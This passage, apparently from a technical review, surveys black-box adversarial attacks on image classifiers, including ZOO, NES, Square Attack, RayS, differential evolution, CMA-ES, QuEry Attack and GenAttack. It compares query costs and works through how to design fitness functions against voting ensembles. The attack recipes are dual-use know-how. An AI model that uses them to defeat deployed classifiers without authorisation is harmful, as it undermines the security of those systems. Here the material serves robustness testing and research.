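The most direct estimate changes one input at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raised and lowered a single colour value by a small amount $h$ and compared the results:

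$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is a loss computed from the model's output probabilities, and $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so estimating the full gradient for a single step takes 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues therefore updated only 128 values at a time, which takes about 256 queries. For large images they also searched for a perturbation with fewer pixels than the image, at first 32 by 32, and enlarged it to fit.

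Natural evolution strategies, or NES, change all the pixels at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, drew $n$ patterns of Gaussian noise $u_i$, tried each pattern and its opposite, and took a PGD step with the result:

$$g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\left[F(x+\sigma u_i) - F(x-\sigma u_i)\right], \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\right)$$

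Here $F$ is the score the attacker wants to raise, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is PGD's projection. A pattern gets a positive weight if it raises the score more than its opposite does. Despite its name, the method is a gradient estimator, equivalent to measuring finite differences along random directions. In targeted attacks on an Inception v3 network, with a bound of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images and took a median of 11,550 queries.

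Both estimates depend on how the output changes over a short distance, so gradient masking can defeat them too. ZOO's $h$ is 0.0001, about a fortieth of one brightness step. If a member rounds its input, the two queries will usually return the same output and the estimate will be zero.

In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) compared attacks on an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, which had masked its gradient. Robust accuracy was 70.6% under one run of PGD and 5.0% under PGD with 10,000 restarts. Bandits, a gradient estimator that improves on NES, reduced it only to 37.3%. Their Square Attack, which estimates no gradient, reduced it to 2.6% in a single run.

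### Comparing candidates

Square Attack is a random search with one candidate. It applies a random change $\delta$ and keeps the result only if the margin $L$ has fallen:

$$x^{t+1} = \begin{cases}\Pi(x^t+\delta) & \text{if } L(\Pi(x^t+\delta)) < L(x^t)\\ x^t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour channel in a stripe to the upper or lower limit of the bound. It then picks a square at a random position and moves each colour channel inside it to one of the two limits. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and the attack stops as soon as the margin is negative. The attack needs only the order of the scores, so it can use differences far too small for a useful gradient, unless rounding has made the scores equal.

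A random step changes a model's score much less than a gradient step of the same size. Take a linear model with the same weight $w$ on each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign shifts the score by $3072\,w\epsilon$. If the signs are random, most of the movements cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift is $\sqrt{3072}\,w\epsilon$, or about $55\,w\epsilon$, which is 55 times smaller and in the wrong direction half the time. NES does somewhat better on this model. With 100 queries it gets the sign right for about 55% of the inputs, so its step has about a tenth of the effect of the gradient step.

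Random search makes up for this by accumulating small gains and by trying changes the target is sensitive to. On a ResNet-50 network, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared changing square blocks of pixels with changing the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign. The scattered changes took 401 queries on average, and squares with one sign per colour channel took 73. They attribute the difference to convolutional filters, which combine neighbouring pixels. Squares would probably not have the same advantage on tabular data, where adjacent columns need not be related.

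A randomised ensemble can cause the acceptance rule to reject real improvements. This can happen when a candidate gets a low margin only because the ensemble drew a weak member, and the search stores that margin as its best so far.

Differential evolution keeps a whole population of candidates and uses the differences between them as its random changes. Its best-known use here is the one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. Each candidate consists of five numbers, the position of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. To make a child, the attack picks three candidates at random and computes

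$$v = x_{r_1} + 0.5\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3})$$

If the three candidates have red values of 100, 180 and 140, the child's red value is 120. The child replaces its parent only if it has better fitness. Because each child competes only with its own parent, the population stays varied for longer than it would if all candidates competed together. The steps depend on the differences between candidates, so they shrink as the candidates become more alike.

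Su and colleagues used 400 candidates and up to 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries, for each targeted attack. On a version of CIFAR-10 that includes blurred and otherwise altered images, they changed the prediction for 64% to 72% of images, depending on the network. An image counted as a success if any of nine targeted attacks worked, so one image could take about 360,000 queries. In a more restricted test on the original CIFAR-10 images, the rates were 23% to 35%, and on ImageNet the rate was 16%. These figures are not comparable with results for a bound of 8/255, because the attack may give its one pixel any colour. A search can also be convenient for choosing which pixel to change, because a position is a whole number and the network's gradient does not show how the loss would change if the altered pixel moved elsewhere.

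Genetic algorithms, such as GenAttack, usually add crossover, which builds a child from parts of two parents. CMA-ES draws its candidates from a Gaussian distribution, ranks them, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best. It also learns which inputs are worth changing together and stores this in a covariance matrix. The matrix has 4.7 million distinct entries for 3,072 inputs and would have 11 billion for a 224 by 224 colour image. Attackers therefore usually evolve a low-resolution perturbation and enlarge it.

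A population of candidates should help if the search has many local optima, where a single candidate can get stuck. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a local search to show that the attack problem has many local optima, and proposes the problem as a benchmark for methods meant to escape them. The paper compares an evolutionary algorithm, four versions of differential evolution and several other methods. However, Square Attack performs well with a single candidate, so many local optima do not by themselves make a population necessary.

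### When every candidate ties

A flat objective is still a problem for a search that uses no gradients. If an ensemble returns only its final vote and no candidate changes that vote, every candidate has the same fitness. A genetic algorithm then has no basis for selection and drifts at random, while Square Attack rejects every change and keeps its initial pattern of stripes.

NES may seem to offer a way out, because averaging over noise turns the jump in a vote into a slope. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the vote is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of $F$ over Gaussian noise is

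$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(x+\sigma u)\right] = \int F(z)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dz$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. $F$ has no useful derivative, but the density does:

$$\nabla_x \varphi_\sigma(z-x) = \frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)$$

Putting this into the integral, and writing $z = x+\sigma u$, gives

$$\nabla G(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[u\,F(x+\sigma u)\right]$$

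Only noise that fools the vote contributes to the gradient, so the gradient points towards the average of the successful noise patterns. An attacker must estimate this average from a finite number of samples. If none of them crosses the boundary, every difference $F(x+\sigma u_i) - F(x-\sigma u_i)$ is zero and so is the estimate, even though distance from the boundary alone never makes the exact average zero.

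The three-member example from the second section shows both outcomes. The margins are $0.5+a$, $0.5+b$ and $0.5-a-b$, and within the bound the vote is wrong when $a$ and $b$ are both below −0.5. The attacker starts at $a = b = 0$ and clips every sample to the bound. With $\sigma = 0.5$, one sample in 40 makes the vote wrong, and the smoothed gradient is (−0.077, −0.077), which correctly points toward lowering both $a$ and $b$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about one sample in 12 trillion makes the vote wrong.

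Images are much harder. In the linear model with 3,072 equal weights, noise with $\sigma = \epsilon$ shifts the score with a standard deviation of about $55\,w\epsilon$. A gradient attack can overcome a margin of up to $3072\,w\epsilon$, or about 55 standard deviations. Even at a tenth of that margin, only about one sample in 67 million would cross the boundary. With larger noise, more samples cross, but the estimate then describes a neighbourhood that extends far beyond the perturbation bound.

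### Starting from the other side of the boundary

An attacker who sees only labels can avoid the ties by starting from an input that the ensemble already gets wrong. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, search over directions and measure how far the attack has to go in each one before the label changes:

$$g(d) = \min\{r : \text{the prediction at } x + r d \text{ is wrong}\}, \qquad d \in \{-1, 1\}^{D}$$

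Here $D$ is the number of inputs. Every entry of $d$ is +1 or −1, so the radius $r$ is also the largest change to any input, apart from clipping at black and white. Two directions that both fail within the bound would tie in an ordinary search. RayS can still rank them, because one may reach an error at a radius of 0.10 and the other at 0.15. The search works as follows:

1. Start with every entry at +1 and record the best radius as infinite.
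2. Flip the signs in one block of the image, at first the whole image.
3. Make one query at the best radius so far. If the prediction there is still right, discard the new direction.
4. If it is wrong, find the new, smaller radius by repeated halving and keep the direction.
5. After trying every block, halve the blocks and continue until the radius is within the bound.

The check in the third step saves many queries because it rejects a useless direction after only one. In the three-member example, flipping both signs at once gives the direction (−1, −1), which makes the vote wrong just beyond a radius of 0.5, within the bound of 1. But if RayS flipped one sign at a time from (1, 1), it would find no error at any radius and never leave that direction. Chen and Gu prove only that their basic version, which flips single entries, reaches a direction that no single flip can improve.

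An attack that sees only labels needs more queries than one that sees scores, but it can still be practical. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a bound of 0.05, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images with an average of 574 queries. Square Attack, which sees scores, averaged 73 with the same type of network and the same bound. Ilyas and colleagues needed far more queries for a targeted attack with labels alone. They started from an image of the target class, gradually moved it towards the original, and rated each candidate by how often randomly perturbed copies kept the target label. This worked on 90% of 100 images but took a median of 2.7 million queries, over 200 times as many as with scores. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price they quote for one commercial service, one such attack would cost about $6,500.

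Evolutionary search can also work at the decision boundary. *EvolBA* (2024) runs CMA-ES using only the model's predicted labels, starting from perturbations based on fractal images. In its tests, it found smaller perturbations than two established boundary attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump.

RayS can also expose a misleading score. Chen and Gu attacked five CIFAR-10 defences with a bound of 0.031, allowing the black-box attacks 40,000 queries per image. Each defence is a single network. The table shows robust accuracy, with 100 steps for both versions of PGD:

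| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

On the first two defences, whose gradients seem sound, RayS was slightly weaker than PGD. On the other three it was stronger by 10 to 22 points, even against the better version of PGD. Although Square Attack uses no gradients, it stayed within about a point of PGD with the margin loss on every row. Both attacks try to lower the same score. Chen and Gu argue that such a score can be a poor guide to how close a candidate is to becoming an adversarial example, whereas the distance to the boundary measures this directly. Replacing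 PGD with a gradient-free search on the same loss may therefore not solve this problem.

### Evolution strategies compared

Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, compared three methods on ImageNet with a limit of 10,000 queries. The simplest, (1+1)-ES, keeps one parent, makes one child by adding noise, and retains the better of the two. It increases the noise if more than a fifth of the children succeed and reduces it otherwise. The other two were NES and CMA-ES. All three evolved a 32 by 32 perturbation and enlarged it to 224 by 224. The table gives the success rate and the mean number of queries for successful attacks:

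| Target and bound | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 0.05 | 80.2%, 38 | 94.9%, 332 | 100%, 156 |
| Inception v3, 0.05 | 69.5%, 114 | 86.9%, 528 | 98.9%, 346 |
| ResNet-50, 0.05 | 70.7%, 89 | 89.8%, 533 | 99.9%, 281 |
| ResNet-50, 0.01 | 22.1%, 1,008 | 35.7%, 1,417 | 83.5%, 1,882 |
| ResNet-50, targeted attack | 6.2%, 4,221 | 4.2%, 2,960 | 77.1%, 4,142 |

CMA-ES had the highest success rate in every row. (1+1)-ES appears to need few queries only because its mean excludes failed attacks. With failures included, it averaged 2,994 queries on ResNet-50 at a bound of 0.05, while CMA-ES averaged 294. The easy cases are little help in judging any of the methods. On VGG-16, the median was three queries for all three methods, so a few random patterns were enough for most images.

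The NES result reflects its settings more than the method itself. Qiu and colleagues ran NES with a population of one, which leaves almost nothing to average, while CMA-ES had 25 candidates per generation. Ilyas and colleagues had reached a 99.2% success rate in targeted attacks with NES, using larger samples and a far higher query limit, though on a different network. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the population explains the success of CMA-ES, but they did not test its effect separately from that of the learned covariance.

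They also left out Square Attack, a random search whose moves are better chosen than those of CMA-ES, a more sophisticated optimiser. In the test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, with the same bound and query limit, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average for ResNet-50, and an attack based on CMA-ES needed 270.

### QuEry Attack

Evolutionary attacks can borrow those moves. QuEry Attack, which Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, introduced, combines a genetic algorithm with Square Attack's stripes and squares. It keeps 70 candidates, carries the best one over unchanged and chooses parents by tournament, taking the best of 25 candidates drawn at random. Two-point crossover then swaps a run of pixels between the parents. The attack minimises

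$$\text{fitness}(\hat x) = f_y(\hat x) - \max_{c\neq y} f_c(\hat x) + \lambda\,\lVert \hat x - x\rVert_2$$

The first two terms are the margin, computed from logits, and the last favours smaller perturbations, with $\lambda = 1$. If an ensemble returned only its vote, the scores of failed candidates would differ only in the last term, and selection would favour those closest to the original image. The attack would therefore do worse than drift if used unchanged.

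Lapid and colleagues tested each network on 200 images. These are the success rates and median queries at a bound of 6/255:

| Dataset and network | QuEry Attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100%, 211 | 99.0%, 248 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100%, 77 | 100%, 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception v3 | 91.0%, 428 | 95.5%, 776 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.0%, 565 | 87.0%, 449 |
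| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 95.5%, 741 | 88.5%, 890 |

QuEry Attack did better in most rows, but on ImageNet the differences are small. Some of its advantage may come from the version of Square Attack that Lapid and colleagues ran. On ImageNet at 12/255, they measured medians of 32, 26 and 5 queries for Square Attack on the three networks, in the order of the table, and 22, 13 and 1 for QuEry Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported 24, 11 and 1 for Square Attack at the almost identical bound of 0.05. Compared with those figures, the population and crossover did not clearly reduce the number of queries. They may still save time, because an attacker can evaluate all the candidates in a generation at once.

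The attack still works well when the target preprocesses its input in a way that blocks the gradient. When the CIFAR-10 target reduced its input to three bits per value, the attack succeeded on 96.0% of images with a median of 72 queries, again at 6/255. With JPEG compression, it succeeded on 93.5% with a median of 287. The evidence that it also breaks adversarially trained models is weaker, because its 85.0% success rate on a robust CIFAR-10 network required a bound of 12/255, 1.5 times the usual 8/255.

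More recent work has not settled how much evolution itself contributes. In their October 2026 survey, Dong and colleagues observe that studies often vary the representation, fitness function, feedback and query budget at once, and they call for controlled comparisons with other black-box searches. The comparison of QuEry Attack with Square Attack is closer to a controlled one than most, since both attacks use the same starting patterns and the same main kind of change. Researchers also continue to propose new optimisers. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) adds a method that moves a group of candidates towards a weighted average of their positions, giving better candidates more weight.

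### Searching over something other than pixels

A gradient-free search can work on any description of a candidate that the attacker can turn into an input. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, evolved the numbers that an image generator turns into a picture. A candidate for CIFAR-10 was a list of 80 numbers rather than 3,072 pixel values. Up to 35% of the generated digits and 75% of the generated object images counted as successful attacks. These rates are not comparable with those above, because the images are entirely new rather than bounded changes to existing ones. The rates also depend on the generator having produced an image of the requested class.

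Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda (2026), in *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost*, evolved mathematical formulas that each generated a whole dataset. They looked for data that XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees, learns badly but another algorithm learns well. The second condition rules out formulas that are impossible to learn. The search found a simple formula on which XGBoost failed because of an undocumented bug in its software library. Dong and colleagues describe how researchers now use evolutionary searches over text to test language models.

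## Running a genetic algorithm against an ensemble

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate inputs, scores each one with a fitness function, and builds the next generation by combining and slightly altering the fitter ones. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues designed *GenAttack* (2018), probably the best-known attack of this kind, for targeted attacks on a single classifier that returns probabilities. In their October 2026 survey, Dong and colleagues credit GenAttack and the one-pixel attack with the basic formulation behind many later evolutionary attacks.

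To use GenAttack on an ensemble, a tester mainly has to replace the fitness function. The new function determines which candidates become parents, and therefore whether combining them is useful.

### GenAttack step by step

Suppose an attacker wants a model to assign an image to the target class $t$, with a perturbation bound of $\epsilon$. GenAttack works as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the image and add random noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every value in each copy.
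2. Query the model on every candidate and compute its fitness.
3. If the model assigns the fittest candidate to class $t$, return that candidate and stop.
4. Copy the fittest candidate, called the elite, into the next generation unchanged.
5. For each of the other $N-1$ places, draw two parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates.
6. Build a child by taking each value from one parent or the other. This is crossover.
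7. Give each value of the child a probability $\rho$ of mutating, which adds random noise between $-\alpha\epsilon$ and $\alpha\epsilon$.
8. Clip the child to the perturbation bound. When all the places are full, go back to the second step.

The fitness of a candidate $x$ compares the target's probability with that of all the other classes together:

$$F(x) = \log p_t(x) - \log \sum_{j \neq t} p_j(x)$$

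The logarithms make early progress count. Raising the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the fitness, whereas raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds only 0.4. Candidate $i$ then becomes a parent with probability

$$s_i = \frac{e^{F_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{F_j/\tau}}$$

where a lower temperature $\tau$ gives the fittest candidates a larger share. The two draws are independent, so the same candidate can be both parents.

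The elite already has a fitness value, so each generation requires $N-1$ new queries. With six candidates, an attack that takes 800 queries runs for about 160 generations.

### The crossover rule in the paper and in the code

Alzantot and colleagues printed the probability of taking a value from the first parent as

$$p = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}$$

This rule works only if both fitness values are positive, but $F$ is negative whenever the target's probability is below one half, as it is for most of an attack. If the parents have fitness −1 and −3, the rule gives $p = -1/-4 = 0.25$, so the fitter parent supplies only a quarter of the values. If the fitness values are 1 and −3, $p$ is −0.5, which is not a valid probability.

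The released code, the UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory's *GenAttack* (2018), uses the selection probabilities instead:

$$p = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(F_1 - F_2)/\tau}}$$

At the code's default temperature of 0.3, the parent with fitness −1 now supplies 99.9% of the values. Anyone implementing the attack from the paper should use this version.

Under the corrected rule, the weaker parent in this example supplies about four of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 child. Parents mix substantially only when their fitness differs by little more than $\tau$. A difference of 0.3, for instance, gives a split of 73% to 27%. When one candidate is much fitter than the rest, GenAttack therefore mostly makes mutated copies of it.

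### Settings

The settings in the paper differ from those that Alzantot recommends in the instructions for the code:

| Dataset and source | Population | Mutation probability $\rho$ | Mutation range $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, paper | 6 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, instructions | 4 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, instructions | 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet, both | 6 | falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | falls from 0.4 to 0.15 |

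The instructions also lower the temperature to 0.1 for the two smaller datasets. The populations are small because every new candidate requires a query. In a test on 20 images, Alzantot and colleagues found that larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries.

For ImageNet, they added two shortcuts. The attack evolves a perturbation of 96 by 96 pixels and enlarges it to 299 by 299, which cuts the number of values from 268,203 to 27,648. It also reduces the mutation settings whenever the search stops improving:

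$$\rho = \max\left(0.1,\; 0.5 \times 0.9^{n}\right), \qquad \alpha = \max\left(0.15,\; 0.4 \times 0.9^{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of plateaus so far, where a plateau is 100 consecutive generations without progress. The code counts a plateau only after 300 such generations while the target's probability is at least 0.4 below the leading class's. It also mutates every value during the first ten generations, regardless of $\rho$.

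This schedule is designed for a search that stalls because it is close to a solution and needs finer steps. When an ensemble returns only its vote, the fitness usually stays flat because no candidate has come near the boundary, and smaller mutations make it even less likely that one will. A tester should turn the schedule off against such an ensemble.

### Results on single models

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, the attack that estimates the gradient one value at a time. They chose a random target class for each image and set the bound to match the average distortion that ZOO produced, which was 0.30 for MNIST and 0.05 for the other datasets. The table gives the success rate and the median number of queries for successful attacks:

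| Target | Images | GenAttack | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 1,000 | 100%, 996 | 98%, 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 1,000 | 96.5%, 804 | 93.3%, 2,064,798 |
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 100 | 100%, 11,081 | 18%, 2,611,456 |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training | 100 | 95%, 21,966 | 6%, 3,584,623 |

GenAttack needed over 2,000 times fewer queries on the two smaller datasets and about 236 times fewer on the ordinary Inception v3. The ImageNet shortcuts account for part of the reduction on Inception v3. Without them, the genetic algorithm still succeeded on every image but took a median of 97,493 queries.

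However, ZOO is a weak baseline. NES, the gradient estimator of Ilyas and colleagues, is more efficient. Alzantot and colleagues list 14,737 queries for NES on the same network and with the same bound, but Ilyas and colleagues reported 11,550, only 4% more than GenAttack needed. The two papers used different images, so this 4% gap is too small to show that evolving candidates takes fewer queries than estimating a gradient.

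Despite its name, ensemble adversarial training produces a single network, so the last row of the table does not show an attack on an ensemble. The target has no aggregation rule and no members that could disagree. The experiment does show that a defence against transferred examples can fail against direct queries.

A further set of experiments used defences that transform the input before the network sees it:

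| Transformation | Bound | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced bit depth | 0.05 | 93%, 2,796 | 95%, 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88%, 3,541 | 89%, 23,822 |
| Total variance minimisation | 0.15 | 70%, 188,416 | not tested |

ZOO succeeded on only 8% of ImageNet images against reduced bit depth and on none against JPEG compression, so GenAttack works better against steps that have no derivative. But the perturbation bound of 0.15 is almost five times the usual 8/255, and the JPEG results would probably be lower at the usual bound.

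Total variance minimisation drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its output changes from query to query, so Alzantot and colleagues averaged each candidate's fitness over 32 queries and counted a success only if the network predicted the target class three times in a row. The transformation cut the network's accuracy on clean images from 80% to 40%, which may have made the attack easier.

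These transformations block the gradient at the input, but the network still returns probabilities, so two candidates normally have different fitness values. A majority vote removes information from the output that the attacker uses to compute fitness. The results therefore suggest that GenAttack would work on an ensemble that transforms its inputs and averages its members' outputs, but they are not evidence that it would work on one that returns only the winning class.

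Averaging probabilities can also hide an attack's progress. In single precision, a member's probability for the true class rounds to exactly 1 once its margin exceeds about 17. An attack that lowers that margin from 25 to 18 therefore changes neither the ensemble's output nor the fitness.

### Fitness functions for an ensemble

For an untargeted attack on an ensemble of $M$ members, let $m_i$ be the margin of member $i$. A tester can measure fitness in at least four ways, which differ in how much of the ensemble the tester has to see:

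| Fitness | Access needed | When candidates tie |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | The ensemble's final scores | Rarely, unless rounding hides the difference |
| Number of members fooled | Each member's label, or the tally of votes | Whenever the same number are wrong |
| Deciding margin | Each member's scores | Rarely |
| One objective per member | Each member's scores | There is no single ranking |

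The combined score is the natural choice of fitness function for an ensemble that averages, because it measures what the attacker wants to change. But if the ensemble returns only its vote, the combined score gives every failed candidate the same fitness.

Using the number of fooled members as the fitness score gives the search a few intermediate steps. In a five-member vote, a candidate that fools two members ranks above one that fools none. But the count changes only when a member's prediction flips, so reducing a member's margin from 5 to 0.1 doesn't improve the score.

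The deciding margin fills in that detail. Sort the margins from lowest to highest and let $k = (M+1)/2$ be the smallest majority of an odd number of members. The fitness is

$$F = -m_{(k)}$$

where $m_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest margin. With two classes, the vote is wrong exactly when this margin is negative. For three members it is the middle one, because the attacker has to fool two and can leave the most resistant member alone.

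With more than two classes, the wrong members also have to agree on the same wrong class. For each wrong class $c$, the tester can take each member's highest score among the other classes and subtract its score for $c$. The result is negative when the member votes for $c$. The $k$-th lowest result across the members shows how close $c$ is to a majority, and the fitness uses this value for the closest class. This takes no extra queries, but it is slightly too strict because a class can sometimes win without a majority.

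Margins are comparable only if the members' logits have similar scales. If one member's logits are ten times as large as the others', its margin will look large even when a tiny change to the image would fool it. Dividing each member's margins by its typical margin on clean images reduces the problem.

Fitness functions that aim to fool every member are less suitable when the ensemble votes, because the attack then needs to fool only a majority. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) uses one such function, a loss, to find inputs that fool several networks at once. Like TA-MOO, this loss reduces the influence of networks that are already wrong but doesn't remove it.

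Some fitness functions also include a term for the size of the perturbation. Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, combine this term with the strength of the attack, and vary the amount and pattern of the starting noise to keep the population diverse. Penalizing perturbation size can greatly change the success rate. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* tested seven algorithms on a single CIFAR-10 network with a bound of 0.1 and a population of 500. Without a penalty, six of the seven succeeded on between 25% and 29% of images, and every success came at the first evaluation, so evolution added no successes beyond those of the random starting candidates. A moderate penalty raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 25% to 82%, but a much heavier one reduced it to 34%.

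Against a randomised ensemble, the tester has to average any of these values over repeated queries, as Alzantot and colleagues did for the random transformation. The tester also has to query the elite again in every generation, so that an elite candidate does not keep its place because of one lucky draw.

### One generation on the three-member example

The second section's example shows how much the choice of fitness matters. Its members have the margins $m_1 = 0.5+a$, $m_2 = 0.5+b$ and $m_3 = 0.5-a-b$, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. Suppose the population consists of four candidates:

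| Candidate | $a$, $b$ | $m_1$, $m_2$, $m_3$ | Members fooled | Deciding margin | Average probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7, 0.2 | −0.2, 0.7, 1.0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.616 |
| B | 0.3, −0.8 | 0.8, −0.3, 1.0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.616 |
| C | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.1, 1.1, −0.7 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.611 |
| D | −0.2, −0.3 | 0.3, 0.2, 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.618 |

No candidate flips the vote, and the best candidate differs across the other measures. D ranks last by number of members fooled but first by deciding margin. C ranks first by average probability, although it is the furthest from flipping the vote.

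Crossover can produce a successful adversarial example immediately. A child that takes $a$ from A and $b$ from B is at (−0.7, −0.8), where the margins are −0.2, −0.3 and 2.0. Two members misclassify it, so the vote is wrong and the attack stops. No other pair can produce such a child, because only A has $a$ below −0.5 and only B has $b$ below −0.5.

How often this happens depends on the fitness. With GenAttack's selection rule, the crossover rule from its code and a temperature of 0.3, the chances are:

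| Fitness | Elite | Chance of drawing A, B, C, D as a parent | Chance that a child flips the vote, before mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final vote | four-way tie | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 3.1% |
| Average probability | C | 25%, 25%, 27%, 24% | 3.1% |
| Members fooled | A, B and C tie | 33%, 33%, 33%, 1% | 5.4% |
| Deciding margin | D | 17%, 12%, 5%, 66% | 1.0% |

Scoring candidates by the number of members they fool works best here because it favours specialists, and A and B happen to specialise in different members. Scoring by the deciding margin does worse than chance because it fills most of the parent slots with D, which has neither of the values the winning child needs.

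Mutation reverses the result. Suppose every value mutates with a range of $\alpha = 0.4$, as in the first generations of the ImageNet settings. A mutated copy of D flips the vote about 3% of the time, because $a$ has to fall by only 0.3 and $b$ by 0.2. Mutated copies of A, B and C never flip it, because each has at least one number that would have to fall by 0.7 or more. The deciding margin is useful for mutation because it measures how close a candidate is to succeeding through small changes, while the count of fooled members identifies parts that crossover might combine. A tester who can see the members' scores could choose some parents by each measure.

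Keeping several different candidates also makes the search less likely to get stuck. A search that starts at C and accepts only improvements in the deciding margin can end up at $a = -0.5$, $b = 1$, where the margins are 0, 1.5 and 0. Every small step from there within the bound makes the deciding margin positive again. The inputs that flip the vote are on the other side of the square, where $b$ is at least 1.5 lower. A population that still contains A and B can reach them by crossover.

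The winning child also shows why a fitness function that rewards fooling every member can misrank candidates when the goal is to change the vote. The reverse hinge loss adds up only the positive margins, and a lower score is better. D scores 1.5, A 1.7 and B 1.8, but the winning child scores 2.0, worse than all three, because its one correct member is very confident. The search has to test the real vote on every candidate, or it may discard a successful attack.

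### Why crossover helps less on images

Crossing A with B works so well because member 1 depends only on $a$ and member 2 only on $b$. To see what happens when every input affects both members, describe the same candidates with two other numbers, $u = (a+b)/2$ and $v = (a-b)/2$. The margins become

$$m_1 = 0.5 + u + v, \qquad m_2 = 0.5 + u - v, \qquad m_3 = 0.5 - 2u$$

A is now at $u = -0.25$, $v = -0.45$, and B is at $u = -0.25$, $v = 0.55$. Both parents have the same $u$, so crossover can only return A or B. The winning input is at $u = -0.75$, $v = 0.05$, and neither parent has either value. Only the numbers that the algorithm swaps have changed, while the ensemble and the set of allowed inputs are the same.

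The number of pixels causes a separate problem. Let $a$ be the average change to the 1,536 values in the upper half of a CIFAR-10 image, and $b$ the average change to those in the lower half, both in units of the bound. In parent A, every upper value changes by −0.7 and every lower value by 0.2. In parent B, the changes are 0.3 and −0.8. If a child takes each change from either parent with equal probability, about half of its upper changes are −0.7 and the rest are 0.3, so its $a$ is very close to −0.2. Its $b$ is very close to −0.3 for the same reason.

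The child is therefore almost exactly D, which fools no members. Random variation around these averages has a standard deviation of 0.013, and $a$ would have to be more than 23 standard deviations below its average to flip the vote. Swapping whole regions avoids the averaging. QuEry Attack's crossover, which swaps a run of pixels, can make a child with the upper half of A and the lower half of B, which is the winner from the worked generation. GenAttack's smaller search space helps a little, because each evolved value controls a patch about three pixels wide, but its crossover still mixes those patches independently.

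In a neural network, the effect of one pixel also depends on its neighbours, so mixing two successful perturbations can destroy the pattern that made each of them work. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, tested a replacement for value-by-value crossover. They join the parents $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ with a curve,

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2\,\delta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\delta_c + t^2\,\delta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

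and use five gradient steps to move the control point $\delta_c$ so that the model's loss is high along the curve. The children are the best points on each half of it.

Kim and colleagues compared the new crossover with an ordinary genetic algorithm that was otherwise the same, with 30 candidates. On a CIFAR-10 network with a bound of 8/255, the ordinary algorithm succeeded on 93.3% of images and averaged 12,329 queries, while the new crossover succeeded on every image and averaged 628. On an ImageNet network with a bound of 4/255, the ordinary algorithm succeeded on 83.3% of images and averaged 16,446 queries, while the new crossover again succeeded on every image and averaged 375.

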